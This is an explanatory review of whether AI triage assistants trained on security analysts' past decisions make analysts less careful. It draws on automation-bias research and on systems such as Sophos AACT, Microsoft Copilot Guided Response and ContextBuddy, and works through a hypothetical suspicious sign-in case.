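# Do assistants trained on security analysts' past decisions make those analysts less careful?

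## Alert triage and the ways people over-rely on decision aids

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for signs of attack. The team works from alerts, which are automatic notices of possible attacks, and receives far more of them than it can study closely. For each alert, someone has to decide whether to close it as harmless or investigate it. Security staff call this decision triage, and it usually falls to the team's most junior analysts, known as first-line or "tier-1" analysts.

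Some analysts now triage alerts with an assistant, which is software that suggests a decision or evidence to look at and leaves the decision to the analyst. One way to build an assistant is to train it to predict what analysts did with earlier alerts, whether or not they were right. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, a review of 48 articles, includes training on analysts' expertise among its requirements for automated tools. An assistant trained on past decisions will tend to suggest what the analyst or a colleague would have done anyway. People may check advice less carefully when it resembles their own judgment, and so miss its mistakes.

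### One alert, from detection to closure

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an employee in a finance department normally signs in from Leeds on a company laptop. One evening someone signs in to the account with the right password, but from an IP address in Lisbon and in a browser the account has never used.

Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID Protection, has a detection called "unfamiliar sign-in properties". According to Microsoft, the service stores information about each user's previous sign-ins and raises an alert when a new one does not fit. It compares properties including the IP address, network, location, device and browser. The detection stays off for at least the first five days of a new account while the service builds a history. The service rates each alert low, medium or high risk, based on its measure of how unfamiliar the sign-in is.

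The analyst who opens the alert has a fair amount to look up. Microsoft's guide *How To: Investigate risk* recommends comparing the sign-in with the user's past activity, including the application, the address, whether the device is registered and whether the person is travelling. The analyst should also look for related alerts in other security tools and for odd behaviour since the sign-in, such as a large download of files from the new location. The most direct check is to ask the employee, probably by phone, because Microsoft cautions that an intruder may also control the employee's email or chat.

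The analyst then closes the case in one of three ways. "Confirm compromised" means the attack is real, "confirm safe" means the alert was a mistake, and "dismiss" means the suspicious activity did happen but was not malicious, as with a planned security test.

Working analysts do not follow the full list. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (2025), Kersten, Beelen and colleagues had five junior analysts at a commercial SOC, each with about three months' experience, think aloud through 400 investigations. Two analysts investigated each of 200 alerts, 22 of which the researchers had generated by replaying attacks. The analysts looked at context, mainly the behaviour of the machine involved, in 97% of investigations. They looked for evidence about the attack or the attacker in 58%, checked whether the alert was relevant in 53%, and considered related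 alerts in 48%. The median investigation took four actions, and the median for the attack alerts was eight. Analysts often relied on memory, remarking that a certain alert came up all the time, but they searched for how often it had come up in only one case.

Analysts leave some evidence unopened even without an assistant, so any measurement of lost scrutiny has to start from these habits rather than from an ideal analyst who reads every log. A short investigation is also not necessarily a poor one. In 24 of the investigations of harmless alerts, analysts cited a "404" reply as a direct reason to dismiss the alert. The web page the machine had requested did not exist, so there was little point in checking whether the site was malicious.

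### What a wrong closure costs, and why most closures are right

Wrongly closing an alert is harmful mainly because the alert may get no further review, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) note in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, and the attack then proceeds undetected. In the Lisbon case, an intruder keeps a working login to a finance account until something else reveals the intrusion.

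Choosing "confirm safe" instead of "dismiss" can make things worse. According to Microsoft, the service should stop counting similar sign-ins as risky after "confirm safe", whereas it goes on evaluating them after "dismiss". An analyst who confirms the intruder's sign-in as safe therefore makes the next one harder to detect. A similar option for the whole account puts it into a "learning mode" so that the service can relearn the user's habits. For new accounts, learning mode turns off the unfamiliar sign-in detection. If it does the same here, the finance account loses that protection while an intruder is using it.

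Analysts don't have time to escalate every alert. *SherAgent* (2026), a study of attack investigation at a SOC that receives thousands of raw alerts a day, found that an analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert. At that rate, an analyst can handle 24 to 48 in an eight-hour shift with no breaks. The pressure is probably growing. In November 2026, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that these attacks exploit known weaknesses quickly and cheaply, and make a lot of detectable noise.

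Most alerts, though, are harmless, and usually the detector has not malfunctioned. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and then studied the views of 21 in more depth. Practitioners attributed most so-called false positives to benign triggers, which are true alarms explained by legitimate behaviour in the organisation. Unfamiliar sign-ins fit this description well. *Unfamiliar Sign-In Properties* (Morowczynski and Lee, 2023), a published detection rule for this alert, lists the expected false positives as users changing to a new device, location or browser, which people do every day. The detector cannot tell a business trip from a stolen password by those properties alone, so the analyst has to supply the local knowledge.

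Real attacks can be extremely rare among alerts. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured the alerts of one working SOC. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 0.01% of daily alerts in that data, or one in 10,000, were linked to true attacks. The rate will differ elsewhere, but any rate close to this creates two problems. A filter that caught every attack and wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless alerts would still produce about 100 false alarms for each real attack. And an assistant that always suggested "close" would be right on 9,999 alerts out of 10,000 while missing every attack, as would an analyst who accepted all its suggestions.

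### What counts as over-reliance

Suppose the analyst's assistant displays the suggestion "close: employee travelling" beside the Lisbon alert. The suggestion is wrong because the employee is at home in Leeds and someone has stolen the password. Security researchers and people who study automation in aircraft cockpits and elsewhere use the same four terms to describe what may go wrong next.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated suggestion instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. For example, an analyst reads an assistant's suggested explanation, "employee travelling", finds it plausible, and closes the alert without checking the travel calendar or the device record.

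An analyst is complacent if, over many alerts, they check the assistant's suggestions less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. An analyst who accepted the last 300 suggested closures of finance-department sign-in alerts and checked only two may be complacent, but the count alone is not enough to tell. As a rough rule, a check is worth making when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the suggestion is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from a missed attack, measured in analyst time, and *c* the time the check takes. Suppose one suggested closure in 1,000 is wrong, and a 15-minute check catches four in five wrong closures. Checking every closure is then worthwhile only if the loss from a missed attack is equivalent to more than about 310 hours of an analyst's time. The loss could well be that large for a finance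 account, but not for a test account with no access to anything, so accepting closures for the test account without checking is a sensible use of time.

An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Ten minutes after the Lisbon sign-in, the intruder sets up a rule that forwards the employee's mail to an outside address. The assistant's summary covers the location and the browser but not the forwarding rule, so the analyst doesn't look for the rule, though they might have found it when working from the raw logs.

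A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion despite contrary evidence. Here the analyst does open the calendar, sees that the employee has meetings in the Leeds office all week, and closes the alert as travel anyway, perhaps assuming the assistant has newer information. A fuller display might prevent the first error but would do little about this one, so the two need different remedies.

None of these terms applies merely because an analyst accepted a suggestion. The analyst may have phoned the employee, confirmed a trip to Lisbon, and then agreed. That closure looks the same in the SOC's records as one made by a colleague who clicked without reading. Both analysts will also nearly always be right, because so few alerts are real attacks. A high rate of agreement between analysts and their assistant is therefore very weak evidence of complacency, since careful analysts would also agree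 often with a good assistant.

Scrutiny, meaning the independent checking an analyst does before accepting a suggestion, has to be measured another way. One measure is the evidence the analyst opened, but an analyst can open a log without thinking about it, and can reach a sound decision from a single item (as with the "404" replies). Another is how many planted errors the analyst catches. These are wrong suggestions that a researcher or manager inserts on purpose, knowing the right answer. They give a better measure of scrutiny, provided they resemble the assistant's real mistakes.

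### Three arrangements that people confuse

People use "AI triage" to mean at least three different ways of dividing work between analysts and assistants, and the worry that analysts will scrutinize alerts less does not apply to all of them.

Some systems close alerts that no analyst sees. Entra ID Protection does this to a degree. When it classifies a detection as a false positive, it automatically dismisses the risk and records "AI confirmed sign-in safe". More ambitious agents investigate alerts before closing them. Tsegai and colleagues tested such agents on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. Five standard designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The researchers' own design missed 3.1%, about seven alerts, and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. These misses are a serious accuracy problem, but they don't show whether analysts are careless, because analysts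 never see the closed alerts unless someone audits them.

Other systems rank or score alerts and leave the verdict to the analyst. The low, medium and high levels on the sign-in alert are an example. Analysts can scrutinize alerts less when they use these systems. Ndichu and colleagues describe overloaded analysts who skim by severity and rely too much on the scores their tools assign, which leaves blind spots that a skilled attacker can exploit. If the team never reaches the bottom of the list, a low score effectively closes an alert unseen.

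In the remaining arrangement, the assistant suggests a verdict and an analyst must confirm it, as in the travel example. Careless review is most worrying here because the organisation is counting on the analyst as a check. If analysts confirm verdicts by reflex, the SOC is in practice closing alerts automatically, even though its procedures still require human review. Analysts can become less careful only when the assistant ranks alerts or suggests verdicts, so the question about imitation concerns those two arrangements.

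### The question

The question is whether analysts catch fewer errors from an assistant trained to imitate analysts than from an equally accurate assistant trained another way.

Almost any decision aid might reduce checking somewhat, so comparing an assistant trained on analysts' decisions with unaided work would wrongly attribute to imitation an effect that all such tools share. A better comparison is with an outcome-trained assistant, which learns from what each alert later proved to be. The two must be equally accurate because analysts can reasonably check a more reliable assistant less. The effect may also depend on whether the assistant is self-trained, learning from the decisions of the analyst who uses it, or team-trained, learning from the pooled decisions of many analysts.

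In a hypothetical comparison, two assistants each make 20 wrong suggestions in 1,000. One was trained on outcomes and the other on analysts' past decisions. Analysts catch 12 of the first assistant's errors and 9 of the second's. They may have checked the second assistant's suggestions less because those looked familiar. Or they may have checked both assistants equally hard, but missed more of the second one's errors because they would have made the same mistakes working alone. Those are shared errors. A copying error occurs when an analyst who would have been right alone goes wrong by following the assistant. The totals do not separate the two types, which need different remedies. Telling analysts to pay more attention will not help much with shared errors, because the analysts already believe the wrong answer is right.

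There are three main views on whether these assistants make analysts less careful. The first is that analysts check familiar suggestions less, because advice that matches their expectations gives them no reason to look further. The second is that they check as carefully as before, or even more so, because they know how they and their colleagues work and can tell when a suggestion is off. The third is that inattention is a smaller danger than mistakes the analyst and assistant share, which even a careful check may not reveal.

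## How an assistant learns to reproduce analysts' decisions

An assistant that imitates analysts is usually built by supervised learning. A program is given past examples, each with an answer called a label, and adjusts itself until its predictions match the labels. Here each example is an old alert, and the label is what an analyst did with it. The procedure does not check whether the analyst was right.

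Suppose 100 past alerts look identical to the program, and ten of them came from real attacks. If analysts looked further and investigated only those ten, the program learns that the next such alert has a 10% chance of being investigated. If analysts missed eight of the ten, it learns that the chance is 2%. A program trained on whether each alert came from a real attack would learn a 10% chance of a real attack in both cases. Imitation therefore reproduces wrong decisions as faithfully as right ones. A single mistake has little effect when analysts usually handle that kind of alert correctly, so the program mainly picks up mistakes that analysts make repeatedly.

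The same gap can distort tests of a finished assistant. Ndichu and colleagues' survey uses separate symbols for an alert's true label and the label an analyst assigned, but developers often have only the second. Freitas and Gharib (2024), in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, released data on a million security incidents and called the grades from customers' analysts "ground truth". The security company CrowdStrike (2025) trained its assistant, Charlotte AI, on millions of triage decisions, and cites more than 98% agreement with its own experts to demonstrate accuracy. If there are only two possible verdicts and those experts are right 97% of the time, an assistant that agrees with them 98% of the time could be anywhere from 95% to 99% accurate.

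Analysts' decisions are still worth training on, because SOCs produce them every day and they carry local knowledge that no general model has. Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, fitted a triage system to the dismiss-or-escalate decisions of analysts at a large company, and they acknowledge that these decisions reflect the company's own assets and appetite for risk, not a universal truth. They give the example of a known threat indicator that analysts used to escalate and can now dismiss, because the company has since blocked it at the edge of its network. What the team would do nearly determines the right answer in a case like that, but whether someone has stolen an employee's password is a fact that doesn't depend on the team.

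### AACT, a model of what the team would do

Sophos, which monitors networks for other organisations, runs a system called AACT that learns from how the company's analysts triage alerts. It predicts whether an analyst would add a new alert to an investigation (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025, *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*).

AACT reduces each alert to 29 numbers. Eighteen are the shares of related alerts that analysts investigated, or labelled malicious, over the last 1, 7 and 30 days. Some of these shares cover alerts of the same category, either at the same customer or across all customers. Others cover alerts that involve the same "entity", such as a user or a machine. Most of the remaining numbers record how many similar alerts there have been, how many of them analysts have dealt with, and how long ago the category last appeared. Only four describe the alert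 itself, for example the stage of an attack to which the suspicious activity would belong.

For one category and one time window, the share of alerts investigated is

*f* = *I* / (*I* + *N*)

where *I* is the number of alerts that analysts added to an investigation and *N* is the number they resolved without one. An alert counts only if it was both raised and resolved inside the window, so alerts still waiting for an analyst are left out.

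Take the Lisbon sign-in again, and suppose the employer is a Sophos customer with this recent history of "unfamiliar sign-in" alerts:

| Window | Resolved (*I* + *N*) | Investigated (*I*) | Share (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 days | 40 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 30 days | 180 | 18 | 0.10 |

All three shares are low, and the most recent is the lowest, so they push the prediction towards "not investigated".

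The entity shares work the same way, except that AACT keeps only the highest share when an alert involves several entities. Sophos's experts had advised that one entity with a bad recent record should be enough to move an alert up the queue. If analysts resolved four alerts about the employee's account in the past month and investigated none, the account's share is 0. If the Lisbon IP address also appeared in two alerts about someone else's account, and analysts investigated one of them, the address's share is 0.5. AACT uses the 0.5, which pushes the prediction back up. If the address had never appeared before, AACT would have given it a share of 0, the same as an address analysts had always cleared. The features for how recently a category appeared can partly make up for this.

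The calculation does not include where the employee was that evening, and the unfamiliar browser matters only if it affects the alert's category. The designers deliberately left out most such details. A machine may be part of a real attack one week and harmless the next, so a model that had memorised the machine's name would need constant retraining, whereas counts of recent decisions update automatically.

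The same design lets a wrong decision enter the system in two ways. Suppose one of the 38 alerts that analysts closed that week was a real intrusion. AACT would then use a weekly share of 0.05 instead of the correct 3 in 40, or 0.075. This error would enter almost immediately, because the counts of analysts' actions lag by no more than five minutes. The wrong closure may also become a training label later. Turcotte and colleagues think this second route matters less, because customers report most mislabelled alerts and Sophos corrects them before the next training run. These corrections let AACT learn from outcomes, but only when somebody notices the mistake.

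### What AACT achieved, and what analysts see

Sophos began with 1,202,868 alerts from six months. It removed the alerts AACT had already closed so that the model would not learn from its own output. This left 474,034 for training, of which analysts had investigated 161,886, or 34%. That share is far higher than the rate of real attacks in raw alerts, partly because earlier filters had discarded a lot of noise.

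The researchers trained the model on older alerts and tested it on newer ones, repeating this ten times. The model combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before, and gives the probability that an analyst would investigate an alert. With the cut-off at 50%, its precision was 78.79%, meaning analysts had investigated about 79% of the alerts it predicted they would. Its recall was 78.21%, meaning it identified about 78% of the alerts they investigated. Both figures measure agreement with analysts, so if an analyst wrongly closed an alert about a real attack and AACT predicted the closure, the test counted the prediction as correct.

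Missing 22% of the alerts worth investigating would be unacceptable if alerts were closed automatically, so Sophos can set a more cautious cut-off. One such setting would have closed 34% of the test alerts, including 1.5% of those that analysts had investigated. In live use over six months, AACT cut the alerts shown to analysts by 61%, with a false negative rate of 1.36%. Sophos estimated that rate by sending analysts a sample of the alerts AACT would otherwise have closed.

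These savings are impressive, but the question of whether analysts become less careful applies only to the alerts that stay in the queue. Each of those has a "threat score" from 0 to 10, which is the model's probability rescaled, and a list of the features that contributed most to it. In one published example, the score is 9.2, and the reasons given are that analysts had investigated a high percentage of similar alerts, both at that customer and elsewhere, and that many investigations had involved the same entities.

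All of these reasons are precedents. They are useful, and the experts Sophos consulted said that analysts look at much the same things when they triage an alert. But a precedent does not show whether the employee is in Lisbon or how carefully colleagues reached their earlier decisions. They may have made a phone call for each of the 38 decisions behind a share of 0.05, or they may have just clicked through them quickly.

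Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response is closer to the arrangement in which an analyst confirms a suggested verdict. For each incident (a group of related alerts), it recommends a grade of true positive, false positive or "benign positive", which means the suspicious activity happened but was harmless. Microsoft retrains it every week on the grades that customers' analysts have given. When grades within an incident conflict, Microsoft uses the majority grade and counts a tie as a true positive. Freitas and Gharib report 87% precision and 41% recall on incidents the model had not seen, again measured against analysts' grades. Customers rated 89% of their interactions with the wider system positively, which suggests they found it useful but doesn't show how many of its wrong grades they caught.

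### Imitating the search for evidence

An assistant can also imitate how analysts choose what to look at before they reach a verdict. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that suggests which information to consult about an alert but doesn't recommend a verdict.

ContextBuddy represents an investigation as a series of requests. At each step, the analyst has some information and either requests another type, such as packet counts or the contents of the traffic, or stops and classifies the alert. ContextBuddy learned through generative adversarial imitation learning, which uses two programs. One produces sequences of requests, and the other tries to distinguish them from sequences recorded from analysts. The first improves until the second can no longer reliably tell them apart.

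Those recordings came from simulated analysts rather than people, because labelled data from SOCs are scarce and expert analysts are hard to recruit. The simulated analysts were programs that learned by trial and error to classify network events. They earned rewards for correct and confident answers and lost points for asking for the same information twice. ContextBuddy therefore imitated programs that had been trained on the right answers and never got tired or had a queue to clear. It may do less well with records of real investigations, which would also include some of analysts' worrying habits.

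The researchers then tested ContextBuddy with 13 volunteers, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before. Each volunteer classified 12 alerts in three sets of four. With all the available information on screen, they were right 65.4% of the time and took an average of 187 seconds per alert. When they saw only the information ContextBuddy had selected, accuracy rose to 86.5% and the average time fell to 142 seconds. In a third arrangement, called "iterative", they could switch between the selected information and everything else. Accuracy was again 65.4%, and the average time was 183 seconds.

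The improvement is large but rests on few decisions. Thirteen people each judged four alerts per condition, and correct answers rose from 34 to 45 out of 52. Seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from one kind of alert, a hard case chosen to produce a false alarm, which nobody had classified correctly without help. Everyone did the iterative condition last, so tiredness may explain part of the drop. Singh and colleagues suggest that non-experts also struggled when the two views of an alert conflicted. Experienced analysts might use the extra information better, but we can't tell from this study.

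This design could help preserve scrutiny because it gives analysts no suggested verdict to accept. The display showed how each piece of information counted for or against each type of attack, so it was not neutral, but the volunteers still had to reach a conclusion themselves. The remaining risk is that the assistant leaves out relevant information. An assistant that had learned from the junior analysts in Kersten and colleagues' field study might leave out related alerts as often as they did, and an analyst who relied on it could make an omission error without ever seeing a wrong suggestion.

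Better training data for such assistants exist. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) released several thousand records of investigations from working SOCs, including the analysts' actions, queries and final verdicts. Developers could use records like these to train an assistant on how real analysts search, including their bad habits.

### Learning from outcomes, or reasoning from evidence

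AACT shows that an assistant built to imitate analysts can be trained on outcomes instead by changing its labels, without changing its design. Turcotte and colleagues also tested the method on a public data set from simulated company networks, where researchers had staged the attacks and knew which alerts belonged to them. Both the labels and the "past decisions" in that test came from this known truth, so the method was trained on outcomes. It caught 90.97% of attack alerts, with a precision of 99.45%. Comparing these figures with the Sophos ones can't show that training on outcomes works better, because the simulated alerts were much cleaner and even a simple rule did nearly as well.

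Outside a simulation, outcomes are hard to get. When an analyst closes an alert and nobody returns to it, the SOC never finds out what caused it. The SOC learns other outcomes from incidents that surface later, customer complaints and staged attacks, so even an assistant trained on outcomes may learn little about the attacks that everyone missed.

A model trained on accurate labels can also perform badly. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a small language model on alerts from a simulator that records exactly which events belong to an attack. After a further round of training that rewarded correct answers, the model wrongly closed more attack alerts of types it had not seen before.

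Other systems use a general language model to investigate each alert, without training it on past alerts. Tsegai and colleagues tested agents of this kind in 2026. In the design that missed only 3.1% of attack alerts, one agent chooses what evidence to gather and gives a verdict. A second agent, which cannot see the first one's private reasoning, challenges that verdict. A third weighs both sides and either decides or sends the case back for more evidence. It requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. The researchers scored the agents against the known facts of a staged attack, which they hid from the agents during the investigation.

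Such agents make mistakes that they did not learn from a SOC's past decisions. In four of the five standard designs, the agents dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches returned no records, apparently treating an empty search as a sign that the alert was harmless. Human analysts may well make the same mistake sometimes.

The system in *CORTEX* also gathers evidence, using set criteria for each type of alert. One criterion for sign-ins is whether two occurred more than 500 miles apart and too close together in time for anyone to have made the trip. Leeds and Lisbon are roughly 1,100 miles apart, so if the employee had signed in from Leeds an hour earlier, this check would flag the Lisbon alert however often analysts had closed similar ones, but AACT's shares would not change.

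An assistant that explains its reasoning may still be an imitator rather than one of these evidence-based agents. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, trained a CrowdStrike model to reason step by step before giving a verdict, using 388,336 alerts that people had labelled. The model earned a reward only when its verdict matched the human label and its answer had the right format. Its 82.6% accuracy again measures agreement with those labels. The labels are still human judgments, though probably better than quick triage decisions, since the researchers estimate that an analyst spends about an hour on each alert.

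When the model got an alert wrong during training, the researchers gave a language model the labelled answer and had it write an argument for that answer. They kept only the arguments that read like independent analysis. This taught the model to explain correct verdicts when the labels were right, but if an analyst had made a mistake, it would have taught the model a persuasive case for that mistake. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* presents the written reasoning as something analysts can read, evaluate and trust. Analysts can check it against the evidence in the alert, which is more than a bare score allows, but its fluency is little evidence that the original label was correct.

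### Whose decisions the assistant learns

AACT learns from the pooled decisions of everyone who triages alerts at Sophos, and it keeps separate counts for each customer but not for each analyst. If 50 analysts split the work evenly, only 2% of the decisions behind a typical share would be the user's own, so an analyst mostly sees colleagues' habits. That percentage could be higher where the same few people always handle one customer, because the customer's own shares influence AACT's predictions more than the global shares do. Turcotte and colleagues have considered giving more weight to experienced analysts, and to labels on which several analysts agree, which would move the system further towards the team's consensus.

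The other imitation-trained systems also pool analysts' decisions. Microsoft's model takes the customer's identity as an input, so it can learn the tendencies of each SOC but not those of each person in it. Chen and colleagues treat the differences between analysts' standards as a problem and aim to merge them into a single standard for the organisation. ContextBuddy learned best from a mixture of different simulated analysts. Charlotte AI learned from CrowdStrike's own experts, but many of its users work for CrowdStrike's customers, so the suggestions they see reflect the habits of people they don't know.

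None of these assistants is trained only on the decisions of the analyst who uses it, so the worry that analysts will approve a copy of their own judgment applies, for now, mostly to systems that SOCs could build. Whose decisions an assistant learns from affects the kind of error to expect. Suppose ten analysts each handle ten similar sign-in alerts in a month. Nine of them always investigate and one, Sam, always closes the alert. An assistant trained on Sam's decisions estimates the chance of investigation at 0, so it repeats Sam's error whenever an alert is real. An assistant trained on the whole team's decisions estimates it at 0.9, which gives Sam a reason to look again.

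If instead Sam investigated and the other nine closed, a self-trained assistant would favor investigating, while the team-trained one would put the chance of investigating at 0.1. If Sam followed the team-trained assistant and the attack was real, the result would be a copying error, because Sam would have caught the intruder without the assistant.

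## What experiments on automation show about lost scrutiny

Psychologists were measuring how well people supervise automated systems decades before anyone trained an assistant on analysts' decisions. Their experiments used autopilots, gauges and photographs, with aids that mostly followed a script. The results show how much less people check when they have an ordinary aid, and which conditions reduce checking further. Because none of the aids imitated anyone, the experiments can't show whether imitation makes analysts less careful.

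### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, sorted people's dealings with automation into four kinds. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse is designers and managers automating a task without due regard for how people will then perform, which leaves operators with only the tasks the machine doesn't do.

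Disuse commonly starts with false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the real event is, and operators learn to ignore the alarm. SOCs already have this problem, since nearly all their alerts are harmless. An assistant adds the risk of misuse, and in triage both failures favor closing the alert. An analyst who has stopped believing the detector is already inclined to close it, and an assistant's suggestion to do so gives them no reason to hesitate.

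The idea of abuse is useful because people can easily blame analysts for their managers' decisions. Suppose a SOC buys an assistant, doubles each analyst's daily quota because of it, and still requires a person to confirm every closure. The analysts will check less because the quota leaves them little choice.

Parasuraman and Riley tie poor monitoring to workload, to how reliable and consistent the automation is, and to how visible its state is. For example, if the assistant has lost its connection to the travel calendar and is inferring travel from old sign-ins, an analyst is probably more likely to check its suggestion if the screen shows this than if it shows the usual green label. They also caution that it is hard to predict how much anyone will use an aid, because individuals differ a lot and the influences on them interact.

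### The founding experiments

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulation on a desktop computer, steering by hand and managing the fuel while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed high for some participants and low for others through four 30-minute sessions. For the rest, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

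After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. High reliability alone doesn't explain this, since some of the constant routines had low reliability. In another test, people who only had to monitor the routine detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability changed. People could evidently see the failures, but missed them when they also had to attend to steering and fuel.

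In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked the more basic question of whether people with an aid miss things that people without one would catch. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), theirs was the first study to compare the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives the design and results in more detail.

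Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Across the flights, 100 events called for a response, such as pressing a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

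| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

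Even so, the aided students did better overall. They gained about 11 correct responses when the aid was right and lost about six when it failed. The aid is therefore worth having unless its 12 failures matter more than about 1.8 times as much as the other events. A triage assistant should fail much less often than 12 times in 100, which raises the break-even point. If it failed once in 1,000 alerts and analysts behaved as these students did, a failure would have to matter about 250 times as much as an ordinary alert to outweigh the gains, as a missed intrusion into a finance account probably does.

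The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, so blind faith does not explain their errors. On average, they estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure for both was 94%. Students made more errors of both kinds if they believed that following the aid made them more accurate, or that it had taken over responsibility for the task. That result is only suggestive, because it comes from 39 people who reported their beliefs after the flights.

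Pilots have made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire they could check. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The experiment had no comparison group without the warning system, so it can't show how much the system hurt their judgment, but it does show trained people failing to make a check they considered necessary.

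### Attention as the common cause

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey review complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately, and explain both largely through attention. They found that complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. An aid with a good record seems the safest thing to neglect, so people attend to a manual task instead, such as steering or reviewing the next alert in the queue.

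Omission errors follow from this, because nobody was looking at the gauge when the aid stayed silent. Commission errors are harder to explain, since the person may have looked at the contrary evidence. But people can look at something without taking it in. In the Lisbon case, an analyst who expects to find a trip may open the calendar and not register what the Leeds meetings mean, because the suggestion has reduced the attention they give to the evidence.

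Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. A SOC therefore shouldn't assume that its senior analysts are immune or that junior ones will grow out of the problem. More specific training may help somewhat. In another of Skitka's experiments, students who had learned about both commission and omission errors made an average of 2.6 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. They did not make fewer omission errors. A warning can make people doubt an instruction they see, but when the aid fails to flag a problem, it gives them no instruction to doubt.

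### When checking less is reasonable

The main objection to this research is that people with limited time ought to check a reliable aid less. Someone who checks rarely will eventually let an error through, but that doesn't prove they were careless, because checking rarely may still have been a sensible choice given how reliable the aid was.

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) defines reliance on an aid as misuse only when a rational decision-maker, weighing gains and losses, would have ignored the aid. By that definition, a count of missed errors isn't enough to establish misuse.

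In one experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, participants saw about 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each, and about half the photographs contained a camouflaged soldier. After each photograph, a "contrast detector" indicated whether a soldier was present, and it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The estimated probability that a participant erred was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues took this as evidence that people relied on the detector too much more often than too little, but a sensible person who got a poor glimpse and relied on a 90% detector would also err more often when it was wrong. They also found no sign that the detector's reliability affected the bias, which is more telling because a rational user would rely on a 90% detector far more than on a 60% one. They point out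 that participants learned the reliability only at the start, and that continual feedback might have changed the result.

The same research group found the opposite failure, too little reliance on the detector, when participants recorded their own answer before seeing its answer. Participants then chose whether a small reward would depend on their own decisions or the detector's. Even among those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate, 81% chose their own. Choosing once at the end is a different task from judging each photograph, so the order of advice may not be the only cause of the reversal. Still, an account of lost scrutiny has to allow for people sometimes trusting their own judgment over a more accurate machine's.

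A check is worth making when it is expected to save more time than it takes, so a quick check can be worthwhile when a thorough one is not. Suppose one in 2,000 suggested closures is wrong. A quick look at the calendar and device record takes two minutes and would reveal half of the wrong closures, while a full investigation takes 15 minutes and would reveal four in five. A missed intruder takes up 400 hours of staff time on a finance account and ten hours on a test account.

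| Check | Time it takes | Expected saving, finance account | Expected saving, test account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick look | 2 minutes | 6 minutes | 9 seconds |
| Full investigation | 15 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 14 seconds |

With these numbers, the objection holds for the test account and for full investigations of finance alerts. But an analyst who skips the quick look on a finance account saves two minutes and loses six on average, so skipping it is complacent even though the assistant is right 99.95% of the time.

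The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows the error rate, which someone who rarely checks has no good way to learn. If one closure in 100 were wrong, 20 times the rate in the example, an analyst who checked two closures would still have a 98% chance of finding no errors. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 2,000, someone would have to check about 6,000 closures without finding an error, even if their checks never missed one. A team might manage that over some months, but one analyst won't. Checking rarely can therefore be a rational response to what the analyst believes about the error rate, even when the analyst has little evidence for that belief.

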